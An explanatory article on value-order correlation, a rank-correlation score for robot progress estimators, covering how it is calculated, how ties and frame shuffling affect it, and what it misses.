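# Value-order correlation: scoring progress estimators by the order of frames in demonstration videos

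## What is a progress estimator, and why is it scored against elapsed time?

Value-order correlation (VOC) is a score for progress estimators, which are models that give each frame of a video a number for how much of a stated task is complete. VOC compares those numbers with the frames' chronological order. An estimator scores high when its numbers rise from the beginning of a competent recording to the end. Researchers at Google DeepMind, the University of Pennsylvania and Stanford University introduced VOC in 2024, along with their own estimator, Generative Value Learning (GVL). Agreement with frame order is now a common test in robot learning.

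*SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025), for example, presents a progress estimator for folding laundry. A robot with two arms has to lift a crumpled T-shirt out of a box, flatten it on a table, fold it and lay it in a corner, which takes one to three minutes when a person steers the robot by remote control. The estimator takes a short run of camera images and the positions of the robot's joints, and outputs a number between 0 and 1. The number should stay near 0 while the shirt is a heap, rise as the shirt gets flat, and reach 1 when the folded shirt lies in its corner.

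Most estimators also take in a description of the task, usually a sentence, because the same image can represent different amounts of progress in different tasks. A flat shirt is the end of the job if the instruction was to flatten it, but only part of the way if the instruction was to fold it. Progress also depends on what happened earlier. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a survey of the field by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a robot that must move several objects one after another. The first and second pick-ups look nearly identical but occur at different points in the task. The survey treats progress as a hidden state that a model has to infer, since no single image shows it.

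Some estimators need no training for this purpose. GVL prompts a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and produces text. The main experiments used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The prompt names the task, shows the opening scene and sets its completion at 0%. It then asks for a short description and a completion percentage for each of the other frames, which are shuffled so that the model cannot simply count upwards. GVL uses 30 frames from each video, whatever its length.

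*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin et al., 2026) covers 114 models that evaluate robot behaviour and groups them by what they estimate. Some estimate whether a task succeeded, others estimate which of two attempts was better, and progress estimators estimate how far along the task is.

### Progress as a reward and as a weight

A robot that learns only from success or failure gets little information from each attempt. If it flattens a shirt perfectly but botches the last fold, it receives the same zero as a robot that never touched the shirt. A running estimate of progress distinguishes these two attempts.

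Progress estimates are especially useful when a robot must learn from video without action labels. A video of someone folding shirts shows what happens to the cloth but doesn't record motor commands, and human hands move differently from a robot's grippers, so the robot has no actions to copy directly. A progress estimator needs only the images, so it can learn from such video what progress on a task looks like and then judge the robot's own attempts. *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training* (VIP; Ma, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) trained a model this way on about 72,000 clips of people doing everyday activities, and used it on robots without further training. *TimeRewarder* (2025) similarly trains a model to predict how far apart in time two frames of an expert video are, and uses the predicted distance as the reward for a robot that learns by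 watching.

The usual reward for a step is the estimated progress *v* after the step minus *v* before it. If the robot pulls a sleeve flat and the estimate rises from 0.40 to 0.45, the reward is 0.05. If the sleeve then springs back and the estimate returns to 0.40, the reward is −0.05. Over a whole attempt, these differences add up to the last estimate minus the first, so a robot gains nothing overall by repeatedly flattening and crumpling the same sleeve. How well this works depends on the estimator's accuracy, because if the estimate rises while the arms are idle, the robot is rewarded for idling.

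The second use is to weight training data when recordings of a robot include its actions but some stretches are better than others. Expert demonstrations are recordings of a person or robot completing a task with presumed competence. The standard way to learn from them is behaviour cloning, which trains the robot's control program, or policy, to reproduce the recorded actions. Ordinary behaviour cloning weights every moment equally, including the moments when the operator fumbled. Chen and colleagues had 200 hours of T-shirt folding of mixed quality. For each short block of actions, they computed the change in estimated progress. They gave full weight to blocks with a clear gain, no weight to blocks in which progress fell, and a graded weight to those in between.

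Starting from a flattened shirt, the robot trained with these weights succeeded in 83% of trials, against 8% for ordinary behaviour cloning on the same recordings. From a crumpled shirt, the figures were 67% and 0%. Each figure comes from only twelve trials, but luck is unlikely to explain gaps this large. With the same weighting scheme and a weaker estimator, success fell to 50% from the flattened shirt and 25% from the crumpled one. Selecting demonstrations by speed was a poor substitute for these weights. A policy trained only on demonstrations that took less than two minutes succeeded in 7 of 12 trials from the flattened shirt and none from the crumpled one.

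VIP had produced a similar result with a towel. After learning from 20 demonstrations, a robot folded the towel in nine of ten trials when training gave more weight to steps with high estimated progress, and in two of ten when it weighted all steps equally. GVL weights steps in much the same way, with a weight that grows exponentially with the change in progress. *Not All Actions Contribute Equally* (2026) uses one estimate, the reduction in remaining distance to the goal, both as the reward when the robot practises and to set how often each example comes up when it learns from a fixed dataset.

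### Elapsed time as a definition of progress

All of this requires some idea of the right number. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, the value of a situation is the total reward the system can expect from there on. GVL uses a particular kind of value function, called a temporal value function. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a function that takes an observation and a goal and returns a number between 0 and 1. Opening scenes have value 0 and scenes that satisfy the goal have value 1. In an expert demonstration of *T* frames, frame *t* has value *t/T*. The frame halfway through a video of an expert folding a shirt therefore has value 0.5, whatever the shirt looks like at that moment.

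Elapsed time can reasonably be derived as a measure of progress. Suppose the robot loses one point for every time step until the shirt is folded. An expert who finishes at step *T* has *T − t* steps left at step *t*, so the value at step *t* is −(*T − t*). Dividing by *T* and adding 1 gives *t/T*, called normalised time. VIP trained its model with nearly the same reward, −1 for every frame except the goal frame, discounted so that distant steps count for less. Normalised time therefore accurately measures how much of this demonstration had passed and how much remained.

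Only the first two parts of the definition refer to the state of the task: it has not begun, or it is complete. The third assigns every frame in between a value from its position in the video, regardless of what the frame shows. Suppose two people each take 100 seconds to finish the task. One person's shirt happens to land almost flat and is smooth after 20 seconds. The other person struggles with the collar until second 80. Normalised time gives the flat shirt a progress of 0.2 in the first video and 0.8 in the second. Chen and colleagues report exactly this spread for fully flattened shirts when labels are taken from frame numbers, and say it causes serious noise in training.

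Elapsed time is an attractive label because every video has frame numbers, while the alternative requires human annotators. Chen and colleagues had annotators mark the start and end of each subtask in 700 recordings of one task. Zhang and colleagues note that labels from time scale very well, though using them assumes that progress and time are sufficiently correlated.

A score based only on order doesn't require progress to equal *t/T*. The flat shirt appears at a different fraction of elapsed time in each of the two shirt-folding videos, but in both it comes after the crumpled shirt and before the folded one. An estimator that gives the flat shirt 0.5 in both videos is off by 0.3 each time when measured against *t/T*, but gets the order right. Scoring by order still assumes that an expert's work always moves forward, which isn't true when there are pauses, setbacks or repeated motions.

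### A test that needs no robot

The obvious way to judge a progress estimator is to train a policy with it and see whether the robot improves, but this is slow. Chen and colleagues compared four policies, two of which relied on an estimator, on the T-shirt task. They tested each policy at two points in its training, on three versions of the task, with twelve trials each. Under their time limits, those 288 trials took up to 14 hours of robot time, in addition to the training. The trials covered only one task on one type of robot, whereas GVL's evaluation spans more than 300 tasks and 20 kinds of robot, many of which another laboratory would not own.

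Policy results are also hard to interpret because, according to Liang and colleagues, they reflect the estimator, the learning algorithm and the control system together. A good estimator can look useless if the robot explores badly, and a mediocre one can look good if the learning algorithm tolerates its errors.

Earlier work had therefore also examined the estimates directly, often by eye. The VIP paper plots the estimated distance to the goal over a few representative videos and compares how smoothly the curves of different models fall. *LIV* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), a successor that also accepts goals in words, does the same with videos of people and robots. One curve had a bump in the middle, and the video showed that the robot, which had to put a hat on a bottle, had lifted the hat higher than necessary. Such inspection can be very informative, because a person can check the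 video to see whether a bump belongs there, but it covers only a handful of videos chosen by the researcher.

The GVL paper calls this earlier practice an "eye-test", which is a little unfair to VIP, because the VIP paper's appendix also reports the share of steps at which the estimated distance to the goal grew. On robot videos this was about 24% for VIP, 32% for its closest competitor and 44% for CLIP, a general model that matches images with text. But this measure compares only neighbouring frames, so a curve that wobbles at every step but clearly falls overall scores badly. Video models had also been scored by frame order before GVL. *Temporal Cycle-Consistency Learning* (2019) used a rank correlation to test how well a model could line up two videos of the same action, and warned that the measure assumes a video without repeated frames.

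VOC replaced inspecting progress curves with a single number per video, which a computer can calculate for thousands of videos without a robot. Ma, Hejna and colleagues proposed it in a 2024 preprint, later published in the proceedings of the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The number is a rank correlation, which measures how closely two lists agree on the order of the same items, on a scale from −1 to 1. One list orders the video's frames by estimated progress and the other orders them by time.

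Ma and colleagues make two claims about value-order correlation. The first is that a good estimator should score high on expert videos, because the values in an expert demonstration rise with time "by construction", meaning that the definition makes them rise. The second is that, under a good estimator, a poor recording should score low, because it tends to contain many frames that look alike. For example, the operator may have tried the same fold three times, or the camera may have been badly placed.

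The first claim says that good estimators score high, but not that only good ones do. Liang and colleagues point out that any output that rises with time will pass. The two claims also rely on the same score, which can be used to test the estimator only if the video is already known to be good, or to test the video only if the estimator is. If a video of shirt folding scores 0.2, the estimator may be unable to interpret cloth, the operator may have fumbled, or one of the robot's arms may have blocked the view. Ma and colleagues first scored GVL on a large collection of robot datasets, most of them expert demonstrations, and acknowledged that weaker recordings among them would add noise. Once satisfied that the estimator worked, they used its scores to rank the datasets in the same collection by quality.

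## How is the value-order correlation calculated?

To score one video, a researcher samples some frames and collects the estimator's prediction for each. The researcher then puts the predictions in chronological order, ranks them by value, and correlates the ranks with the frame numbers. The estimator's score on a dataset is the mean correlation over many videos.

GVL predicts a whole-number percentage for each of 30 frames per video. *OpenGVL* (Budzianowski, Wiśnios et al., 2025) repeated the GVL test with publicly available models and used only 15 frames, because some of those models can't take in many images at once. GVL's averages cover 20 videos per dataset, and OpenGVL's cover 50.

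Suppose the video shows a robot folding a shirt, and the sample has only six frames. The estimator's predictions rise, except in the fourth frame, where one of the robot's arms hides most of the shirt and the estimate drops to 20%.

| Frame number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction (%) | 0 | 40 | 60 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Rank of the prediction | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
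| Difference between rank and frame number (*d*) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

Spearman's rho is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation coefficient, calculated on ranks instead of on the values themselves. If no two predictions are equal, it simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of frames. The squared differences in the table add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/210 = 0.83.

Kendall's tau works with pairs of frames. A pair is concordant if the later frame has the higher prediction, and discordant if it has the lower one. With *C* concordant and *D* discordant pairs,

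τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

Six frames make 15 pairs. Frame 4 has a lower prediction than frames 2 and 3, which makes two discordant pairs, and the other 13 are concordant. Tau is therefore (13 − 2)/15, or 0.73. Without ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2, which is 87% in this example. Rho has no equally simple interpretation.

Both measures equal 1 when the predictions rise from every frame to the next and −1 when they always fall. Rho penalises small misplacements less than tau does and large ones more, because it squares the distance by which each frame is out of place. If an estimator orders 30 frames perfectly except that it swaps two neighbours, rho falls by 0.0004 and tau by 0.005. If it swaps the first frame with the last instead, rho falls to 0.63 and tau to 0.74. Rho's weighting suits this purpose fairly well, because neighbouring frames in a 30-frame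 sample of a one-minute video are only two seconds apart and may show almost the same scene.

VOC usually means Spearman's rho, although the early descriptions are ambiguous. Ma and colleagues write only "rank-correlation" in their formula. Budzianowski and colleagues' paper allows either Spearman or Kendall, while OpenGVL's *Task Completion Leaderboard* specifies Spearman. The choice matters when comparing results because Kendall's tau is usually smaller than Spearman's rho. *TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) reports both, and on its own benchmark one estimator scores 0.94 by Spearman and 0.86 by Kendall.

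### The published formula

The formula in the GVL paper, without its notation for shuffled frames, is

VOC = rank-correlation(argsort(*v*₁, …, *v*ₜ), arange(*T*))

Argsort and arange are functions in NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. Arange(*T*) produces the numbers from 0 to *T* − 1, which stand for the frames in chronological order. (Counting from 0 instead of 1 makes no difference to a correlation.)

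Argsort returns the frame numbers, listed from the lowest prediction to the highest, rather than the ranks of the predictions. In the shirt example it returns 1, 4, 2, 3, 5, 6, because frame 1 has the lowest prediction, frame 4 the next lowest, and so on. The ranks were 1, 3, 4, 2, 5, 6. The two lists are inverses of each other. For example, frame 4 has the second-lowest prediction, so the fourth rank is 2 and the second entry of the argsort list is 4.

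If there are no ties, using the inverse leaves the score unchanged. A frame with number *i* and rank *r* adds (*r* − *i*)² to the sum in Spearman's formula. In the argsort list, the number *i* is in position *r* and adds (*i* − *r*)², which is the same amount. In the example, the squared differences again add up to 6, so rho is still 0.83. Tau is also unchanged, because two frames in the wrong order in one list are also in the wrong order in the other. The argsort list has two such pairs, 4 before 2 and 4 before 3, so tau is still 11/15.

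The formula works only if the predictions are put back in chronological order before argsort is applied. Ma and colleagues print it with the subscripts of the shuffled frames, and Budzianowski and colleagues also describe its inputs as shuffled. Following these descriptions literally would give meaningless scores. Suppose the model sees the six frames in the order 3, 6, 1, 5, 2, 4 and predicts 60, 100, 0, 80, 40, 20. Argsort turns these predictions into 3, 6, 5, 1, 4, 2, and the correlation with 1 to 6 is −0.43 instead of 0.83. A flawless estimator would score −0.09 on the same shuffle and average about 0 over many videos, because its score would depend only on the shuffle.

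GVL averages 0.74 on RT-1, a large collection of robot demonstrations, so the calculation must have restored the frame order, even if the subscripts suggest otherwise. Similarly, the online demonstration by Ma and colleagues shuffles the frames of an uploaded video, collects the predictions, and lets the user switch back to the true order to see the progress curve.

Chen, Harrison and colleagues apply the same formula to scores from their method, TOPReward. It gives a VLM the video from its beginning up to some moment, together with a statement that the video completes the task. The score for that moment is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to "True" as the answer. TOPReward repeats this for longer and longer stretches of video, so the scores are already in chronological order and do not need to be rearranged.

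### Ties and constant outputs

The equivalence between ranks and argsort fails when two frames have the same prediction. Such ties are likely with GVL, since a model that outputs multiples of ten has only eleven possible values for 30 frames. An accurate estimator also produces ties, because it repeats the same value while the robot pauses.

The standard treatment gives tied frames the average of the ranks they share, so two frames that tie for third and fourth place both get 3.5. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, spell out this rule when they define their Spearman score, which they calculate for each recording and then average. With average ranks, the short formula for rho no longer holds exactly, and one has to calculate the Pearson correlation of the ranks:

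ρ = Σ(*rᵢ* − *m*)(*i* − *m*) / √(Σ(*rᵢ* − *m*)² · Σ(*i* − *m*)²)

Here *rᵢ* is the rank of frame *i*, and *m* is the average rank, (*n* + 1)/2. Kendall's tau also has a version that corrects for ties, tau-b, which has a smaller denominator when some pairs are tied.

Argsort gives tied frames different ranks instead of averaging their ranks, and a stable argsort keeps them in their input order. If the frames were in chronological order, every tie counts as correct, and the estimator gets credit for distinctions it didn't make. The following table shows the effect for a video of 30 frames.

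| Predictions over 30 frames | Rho with average ranks | Tau-b | Rho after a stable argsort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 different values, always rising | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Five rising levels, six frames each | 0.98 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 0% for the first half, 100% for the second | 0.87 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 0% until the last frame, then 100% | 0.31 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| The same value for every frame | undefined | undefined | 1.00 |

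RoboReward, a VLM trained to judge robot videos, rates completion on a scale from 1 to 5. Even if it placed every frame in the right fifth of the task, its rho could not exceed about 0.98. In general, *k* equal levels limit rho to roughly √(1 − 1/*k*²), so even a crude output can score surprisingly high. An estimator that can tell only whether a frame is in the first or second half of the video scores 0.87 with average ranks. That is more than the 0.83 in the shirt example, where the estimator distinguished all six frames and misjudged one.

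If an estimator outputs the same value for every frame, all 30 frames tie. With average ranks, they share rank 15.5, so the ranks don't vary and the correlation is zero divided by zero. If a stable argsort ranks the frames from chronological order instead, the same output scores a perfect 1. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 35 tasks for two-armed robots, avoids both outcomes by assigning 0 to constant predictions. This is sensible because a constant output gives no information about the order of the frames.

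The rule for constant outputs can change an average considerably. Suppose an estimator scores 0.8 on each of ten videos and outputs a constant on ten harder ones. Its mean is 0.4 if constants count as 0, and 0.8 if the software drops undefined scores. A stable argsort would give each constant output a score of 1 and raise the mean to 0.9, so the estimator would score higher on the videos it couldn't interpret than on the others.

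A program can also apply argsort to the shuffled predictions before converting the result to true frame numbers. A stable sort then leaves tied frames in shuffled order, so a constant output scores about 0 on average. Without ties, the order of the two steps doesn't affect the score.

The three papers that print the argsort formula don't specify in their definitions how to order ties, but results in *TOPReward* suggest that ties aren't broken chronologically. When Chen, Harrison and colleagues ran GVL's method on Molmo2-8B, a small open model, its predictions on 33 robot datasets had a mean absolute error of 0.500, a tau-b of 0.000 and a VOC of −0.019. An estimator that outputs 0% for every frame has an average error of about one half when true progress rises evenly from 0 to 1, so the model was probably giving constant answers most of the time. If so, breaking ties chronologically would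 have produced a VOC close to 1.

### What scores would guessing produce?

An estimator that orders the frames at random has an expected rho of 0, but its scores on individual videos vary. For videos with *n* frames and no ties, the standard deviation of these scores is exactly 1/√(*n* − 1). The derivation starts by subtracting the average from each list of ranks, which gives both lists the same sum of squares, *S*. Rho is then the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, divided by *S*. If one list is in random order, the sum of products has an expected value of 0 and a variance of *S*²/(*n* − 1), so rho has a variance of 1/(*n* − 1).

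| Frames per video | Standard deviation of rho | Range that holds about 95% of random orderings |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (OpenGVL) | 0.27 | −0.52 to 0.52 |
| 30 (GVL) | 0.19 | −0.36 to 0.36 |

A score of 0.3 on a single video is therefore weak evidence that an estimator detected any progress. Kendall's tau varies less, with standard deviations of 0.19 for 15 frames and 0.13 for 30, so the two measures need different thresholds.

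Averages are much more reliable. The standard deviation of a guesser's mean score is about 0.04 for 50 videos of 15 frames (0.27/√50), and about the same for 20 videos of 30 frames. As a check, Liu and colleagues ran a reference estimator that draws a random number for each frame, and its mean score was 0.002.

In OpenGVL, Budzianowski and colleagues tested Gemma-3-4b, a small open model from Google, on four datasets, with and without worked examples in the prompt. Its eight average scores lie between −0.05 and 0.05, and their typical distance from zero (the root mean square) is 0.035, almost exactly what guessing would produce. The eight averages of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model from Alibaba, have a typical distance of only 0.013. Random orderings would rarely produce averages that close to zero. Perhaps the model often gave every frame the same number and the scoring program counted those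 videos as 0.

The 0.04 applies only to estimators that guess. The uncertainty in a capable estimator's average depends on how much its scores vary between videos. If their standard deviation is 0.3, the mean of 20 videos has a standard error of 0.07, and a gap of 0.1 between two estimators could easily be due to chance. An average can also include scores unrelated to frame order, such as the −1 in GVL's results when the model refused to answer.

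The formula for the spread also assumes that a guesser is equally likely to produce any order. That is reasonable when the model receives shuffled frames. But an estimator that receives the frames in sequence may produce a smooth curve, which often correlates strongly with time even if it drifts at random. Scoring more frames doesn't solve this. With 1,000 frames the formula gives a standard deviation of only 0.03, but the real spread is far larger because neighbouring predictions on a smooth curve are nearly the same.

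### What do ranks leave out?

Ranks preserve only the order of the predictions. If the estimator in the shirt example had output 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6%, it would have scored a perfect 1, although the last frame shows a folded shirt. Compared with steady progress from 0 to 100%, those predictions are off by 47 percentage points on average. The original predictions are off by only 13 points but score lower, at 0.83, because they drop in frame 4.

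This insensitivity is useful because estimators don't all output percentages. Of those Liu and colleagues compare, one predicts the number of seconds remaining, another measures the similarity between an image and the instruction, and TOPReward outputs the logarithm of a probability. VOC can score all of them without converting their outputs to a common scale, although the remaining time needs its sign reversed so that higher values mean further along.

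The drawback is that VOC can rank two estimators differently from a metric that accounts for the size of the predicted values. Chen, Harrison and colleagues ran TOPReward on two versions of Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba, and reported both VOC and the mean absolute error of the rescaled predictions. On the 33 robot datasets, the larger version had a higher VOC (0.890 against 0.874) but also a larger error (0.191 against 0.163).

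Step sizes are especially important when changes in the estimate serve as the reward. Predictions of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100% have a VOC of 1, but 96% of the reward arrives at the last step. A robot trained on this reward would do little better than one trained only on success or failure. An estimator that rises by 20 points at each step has the same VOC but would provide much more useful feedback.

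Ranking within each video also removes differences in level between videos. An estimator could give one successful attempt values rising from 0 to 10% and another values rising from 90 to 100%, and both would score 1. Someone who used those values to choose the better attempt would be misled, and the error would not show up in VOC.

For the same reason, VOC can't show whether the task was finished. Suppose the recording of the shirt stops when the shirt is flat but not yet folded. An accurate estimator might output 0, 20 and 40% for three frames, and another might output 0, 50 and 100%. Both get a VOC of 1, although the second wrongly indicates that the shirt is folded.

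Rescaling can hide the same mistake. To draw progress curves and calculate VOC, Chen, Harrison and colleagues rescale TOPReward's scores so that the lowest in each video becomes 0 and the highest becomes about 1. This keeps the scores in the same order, so it can't change VOC, but the curve of an abandoned attempt also reaches the top of the scale. They therefore use the model's unscaled probabilities to detect success. They also caution that VOC measures only temporal order, not whether an estimator takes the instruction into account. An estimator that gave a shirt-folding video the same rising scores for "fold the shirt" and "open the drawer" would have a VOC of 1 with either instruction.

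## Why are the frames shuffled before the model sees them?

When a VLM receives the frames of a video in order, it can get a high VOC without using the images. The prompt asks for one completion percentage per frame, and a list such as 0, 5, 10, 15 is a plausible answer for almost any video. Ma and colleagues found that VLMs tend to answer this way, giving steadily rising percentages whether or not the robot was doing well, and often regardless of the instruction.

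Their tentative explanation is that VLMs learn to describe videos and answer questions about them from ordered frames, so the order becomes a cue. But order seems to matter little when VLMs answer questions about videos. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) compared accuracy with ordered and shuffled frames, and in 38 of 41 comparisons the confidence interval for the difference included zero. For example, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 37% of one set of questions correctly with ordered frames, 40% with shuffled frames and 17% with no frames.

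The percentages may rise simply because a VLM writes its answer piece by piece, basing each piece on the text so far. After 5, 10 and 15, the most likely next number is 20, whatever the next image shows.

### How GVL asks for progress

GVL puts the frames in random order. If the shuffled sequence for a 30-frame expert video begins with frames 17, 4 and 26, the correct answers by normalised time are about 57%, 13% and 87%, and the next number can't be predicted from the previous ones.

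The prompt tells the model that it is an expert roboticist, gives it the task and the initial scene, marked as 0%, and defines 100% as full completion. It asks for a description and a percentage for each frame, warns that the frames are in random order, and asks the model to pay attention to each one. Ma and colleagues used the same wording for all 50 datasets they took from Open X-Embodiment, a shared collection of robot recordings. When a dataset had no written instructions, they supplied the last frame of the video as the goal.

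The initial scene serves as an anchor that shows which direction the video runs, because many videos are also physically plausible in reverse. If the instruction is "move the cup", shuffled frames of a cup sliding from left to right could also show it sliding from right to left. A model that reconstructs the sequence perfectly but in reverse scores −1 instead of 1. An instruction such as "open the drawer" already makes the direction clear, so the anchor should matter most when the instruction is vague. Ma and colleagues don't report results without the anchor.

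The anchor should not count towards the score, since the prompt gives its value. If it did count, an estimator that placed the first frame correctly and ordered the rest at random would have an expected rho of 3/(*n* + 1), which is 0.10 for 30 frames and 0.19 for 15.

The model predicts all the percentages in one response, so it has every frame and all its earlier answers in view:

*vₜ* = VLM(*o*₁, …, *o*_T; *v*₁, …, *v*ₜ₋₁; task)

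Here *o* stands for a frame and *v* for a prediction, numbered in the order the model receives them. The model sees its earlier predictions so that it can keep new ones consistent with them. A conventional value function learns consistency from the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a situation equal to the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next situation. VLMs have no such training, so separate questions about separate frames can produce inconsistent numbers. If the model has already given one frame 50%, it can place the next frame above or below that.

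The prompt can also include worked examples, other videos with shuffled frames and the correct percentage for each frame. Ma and colleagues used up to five examples, or 150 images. Examples helped even when they showed a different task, or a person doing the task by hand. But the percentages come from normalised time, so the model can also learn the scoring convention from them. If the robot in an example spends a third of the video reaching for the shirt, the model can learn to call that stage 33%. Part of the improvement may therefore come from learning how long each stage takes rather than recognising progress better.

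### What happens without shuffling?

To test whether predicting all frames together helps, Ma and colleagues asked the model for each frame's percentage separately. On a subset of RT-1, the average VOC was −0.08, compared with 0.74 for the full method. Asking separately removed both the other frames and the earlier answers, so the result doesn't show which of the two the model needed.

Testing the effect of shuffling requires videos in which rising percentages would be wrong. The test used 1,000 recorded attempts at each of six simulated tasks for ALOHA, a two-armed robot, by a policy that succeeded about half the time. With shuffled frames, the scores of successful and failed attempts had clearly different distributions. With ordered frames, the two distributions were nearly the same, because the model predicted rising progress for failures too.

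When the frames were shuffled, scores for failed attempts were spread roughly evenly from −1 to 1. Ma and colleagues interpret this as the model's inability to recover the order, but random guesses would cluster around zero. About 95% of random orderings of 30 frames score between −0.36 and 0.36, whereas only 36% of evenly spread scores would fall in that range. The predictions must often have followed something that changed gradually during the attempt. Some may even have been right, because a good estimator should report falling progress if a robot picks up an object early on and then carries it away from its destination.

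Another experiment tested whether the model used the instruction. Ma and colleagues took videos of 13 real ALOHA tasks and scored each with all 13 instructions. Without shuffling, scores were high whatever the instruction. With shuffling, the matching instruction produced the highest score on 9 of the 13 tasks, compared with about one expected by chance. This is good evidence that the instruction affected the answers, but not necessarily that it affected the order of the predictions. In many mismatched cases, the model refused to answer and stated that the frames and the instruction were unrelated. Elsewhere, Ma and colleagues scored refusals as −1. If they did so here, a model could have produced much of the pattern by refusing mismatched videos and sorting the frames of all the others in the same way.

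These experiments used Gemini 1.5 Pro, but newer models had the same weakness in 2025. Before running their benchmark, Budzianowski and colleagues gave unshuffled videos to its closed models, GPT-4o and two versions of Gemini 2.5. They found that the models still relied too much on frame order, but published no scores for this check. They shuffled the frames in all later tests.

Comparing the predictions with known progress tests them more directly. In *ROVER*, Schroeder, Biza and colleagues (2025) made 543 simulated kitchen videos by inserting random movements into expert demonstrations, so that some attempts went off course and recovered while others never finished. They calculated true progress from the distances between the gripper, the object and the goal. They ran GVL and an otherwise similar method that kept the frames in order. With ordered frames, the predictions often rose steadily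 through pauses and setbacks, and shuffling reduced this problem.

Shuffling still did not make the predictions reliable. On videos of incomplete tasks, both methods' predictions deviated strongly from true progress. Schroeder and colleagues also used the frame descriptions to answer questions about whether particular events had occurred. With both methods, the answers included nearly every event that had occurred, but at least half of the events in the answers had not. Schroeder and colleagues found another remedy that keeps the frames in order but gives the model only the first, previous and new frames at each step. On short tasks, this worked at least as well as GVL.

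More recent results complicate the case for shuffling. In *ARS*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.6-27B, an open VLM, a GVL-style prompt with the first frame fixed and the others either ordered or shuffled. One test used 500 simulated videos of a robot moving one of two objects, each paired with a correct instruction and one that named the other object. Ordered frames worked better than shuffled ones. With ordered frames and the correct instruction, VOC was 0.64. With the wrong instruction, predicted progress rose during only 10% of the video on average, so this model was not simply raising its estimate with each frame.

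Ordered frames failed differently on longer tasks. The recordings averaged 390 frames, and Hu and colleagues put every frame in the prompt. They trained a policy only on blocks of ten actions during which predicted progress rose.

| Training data for the policy | Blocks with no change in predicted progress | Blocks kept | Policy success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected with ordered frames | 95% | 4% | 0% |
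| Selected with shuffled frames | 71% | 15% | 34% |
| Everything | – | 100% | 44% |

With ordered frames, the predictions were almost flat instead of rising steadily. Coarse percentages can't fully explain this, since another estimator in the study had only 11 possible outputs, yet its output stayed the same in only 77% of blocks. Shuffling added variation, but the resulting selection was worse than no selection. These results provide little evidence about GVL's usual setting, which uses only 30 frames. But they show that the effect of frame order depends on the model and the length of the input, so researchers need to check it for each new estimator.

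### Better predictions or a harder test?

Shuffling the frames can improve an estimator's predictions and make a high VOC harder to achieve. Researchers need different evidence for each effect.

VOC on expert videos can't show whether shuffling brings a model's predictions closer to the true state of the task, because a model that counts upwards already scores close to 1. Shuffling could make such a model's predictions much more accurate and still lower its score. The most useful evidence above therefore comes from failed attempts, wrong instructions and simulations with known progress.

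Shuffling guards against models scoring well without using the images, even if it makes the predictions worse. A clock baseline, which ignores the images and raises its output steadily with playback time, scores 1 when the frames are in order. If it instead raises its output with each frame's position in a shuffled sequence, it scores 0 on average.

Shuffling isn't equally useful for all estimators. VIP and LIV evaluate each image separately, so their outputs are the same in any order. TOPReward evaluates longer and longer stretches of video, all starting from the beginning, so shuffling the frames within each stretch would still leave its length as a clue to elapsed time.

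Some researchers shuffle frames only during training. *RynnValue* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to predict how many seconds remain until a task is complete. Each training example had eight frames from irregularly spaced moments. In half of the examples, the frames were in random order. In the rest, they moved mostly forward with occasional jumps back. In use, the model receives frames in chronological order.

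Huang and colleagues tested how well the model could rank different attempts at the same task, from failures to clean successes, whereas VOC ranks frames within one video. Average agreement with the correct ranking, measured by Kendall's tau, was 0.70 for the full model and 0.16 for a version trained without shuffling. Training on evenly spaced frames lowered tau almost as much, to 0.21, probably because the correct answers then change in equal steps, a pattern the model can learn without interpreting the images.

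GVL lets the model see its earlier predictions for consistency, whereas Huang and colleagues hid them when training RynnValue, because a model can extend a smooth curve from its previous values and miss a setback. When they let the model see its earlier predictions but kept the shuffling, tau fell only to 0.61. A frame's position in the sequence was therefore a much more harmful shortcut than the earlier predictions, at least for this model.

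RynnValue receives frames in order when it is used, so its training doesn't protect a VOC calculated from its predictions. An evaluator would need another safeguard, such as playing the video backwards, as *RoboBrain 2.5* (2026) does.

Liang and colleagues describe GVL's shuffling as a counter to the assumption that progress increases with time. Shuffling does counter that assumption in the model's input, but the score still depends on it, because VOC is highest when predictions rise throughout the video. If an expert drops a shirt and picks it up again, an estimator that correctly reports the setback scores lower with or without shuffling.

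### What can shuffled images still reveal?

Shuffling keeps the model from inferring time from a frame's position, but the images can still show when they were recorded. A clock may be visible in the background, daylight may fade during a long recording, a shadow may cross the table, or a loose camera may slowly tilt. A model that receives all the frames together could sort them by any of these changes without understanding the task.

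Even a noisy clue could reveal much of the frame order. Suppose the image darkens steadily during the video, and the total change is five times the standard deviation of the random variation between frames. Sorting the frames by brightness would then give a rho of about 0.8. This possibility makes the score ambiguous even if no VLM does it, and the GVL experiments don't test for it. The failed attempts came from a simulator, where lighting and cameras normally stay fixed. The wrong-instruction test used real videos, but a model that refuses mismatched pairs could still sort frames by brightness when the video and instruction match. A direct test would hide the robot and the objects and check whether the background alone still produces a positive VOC.

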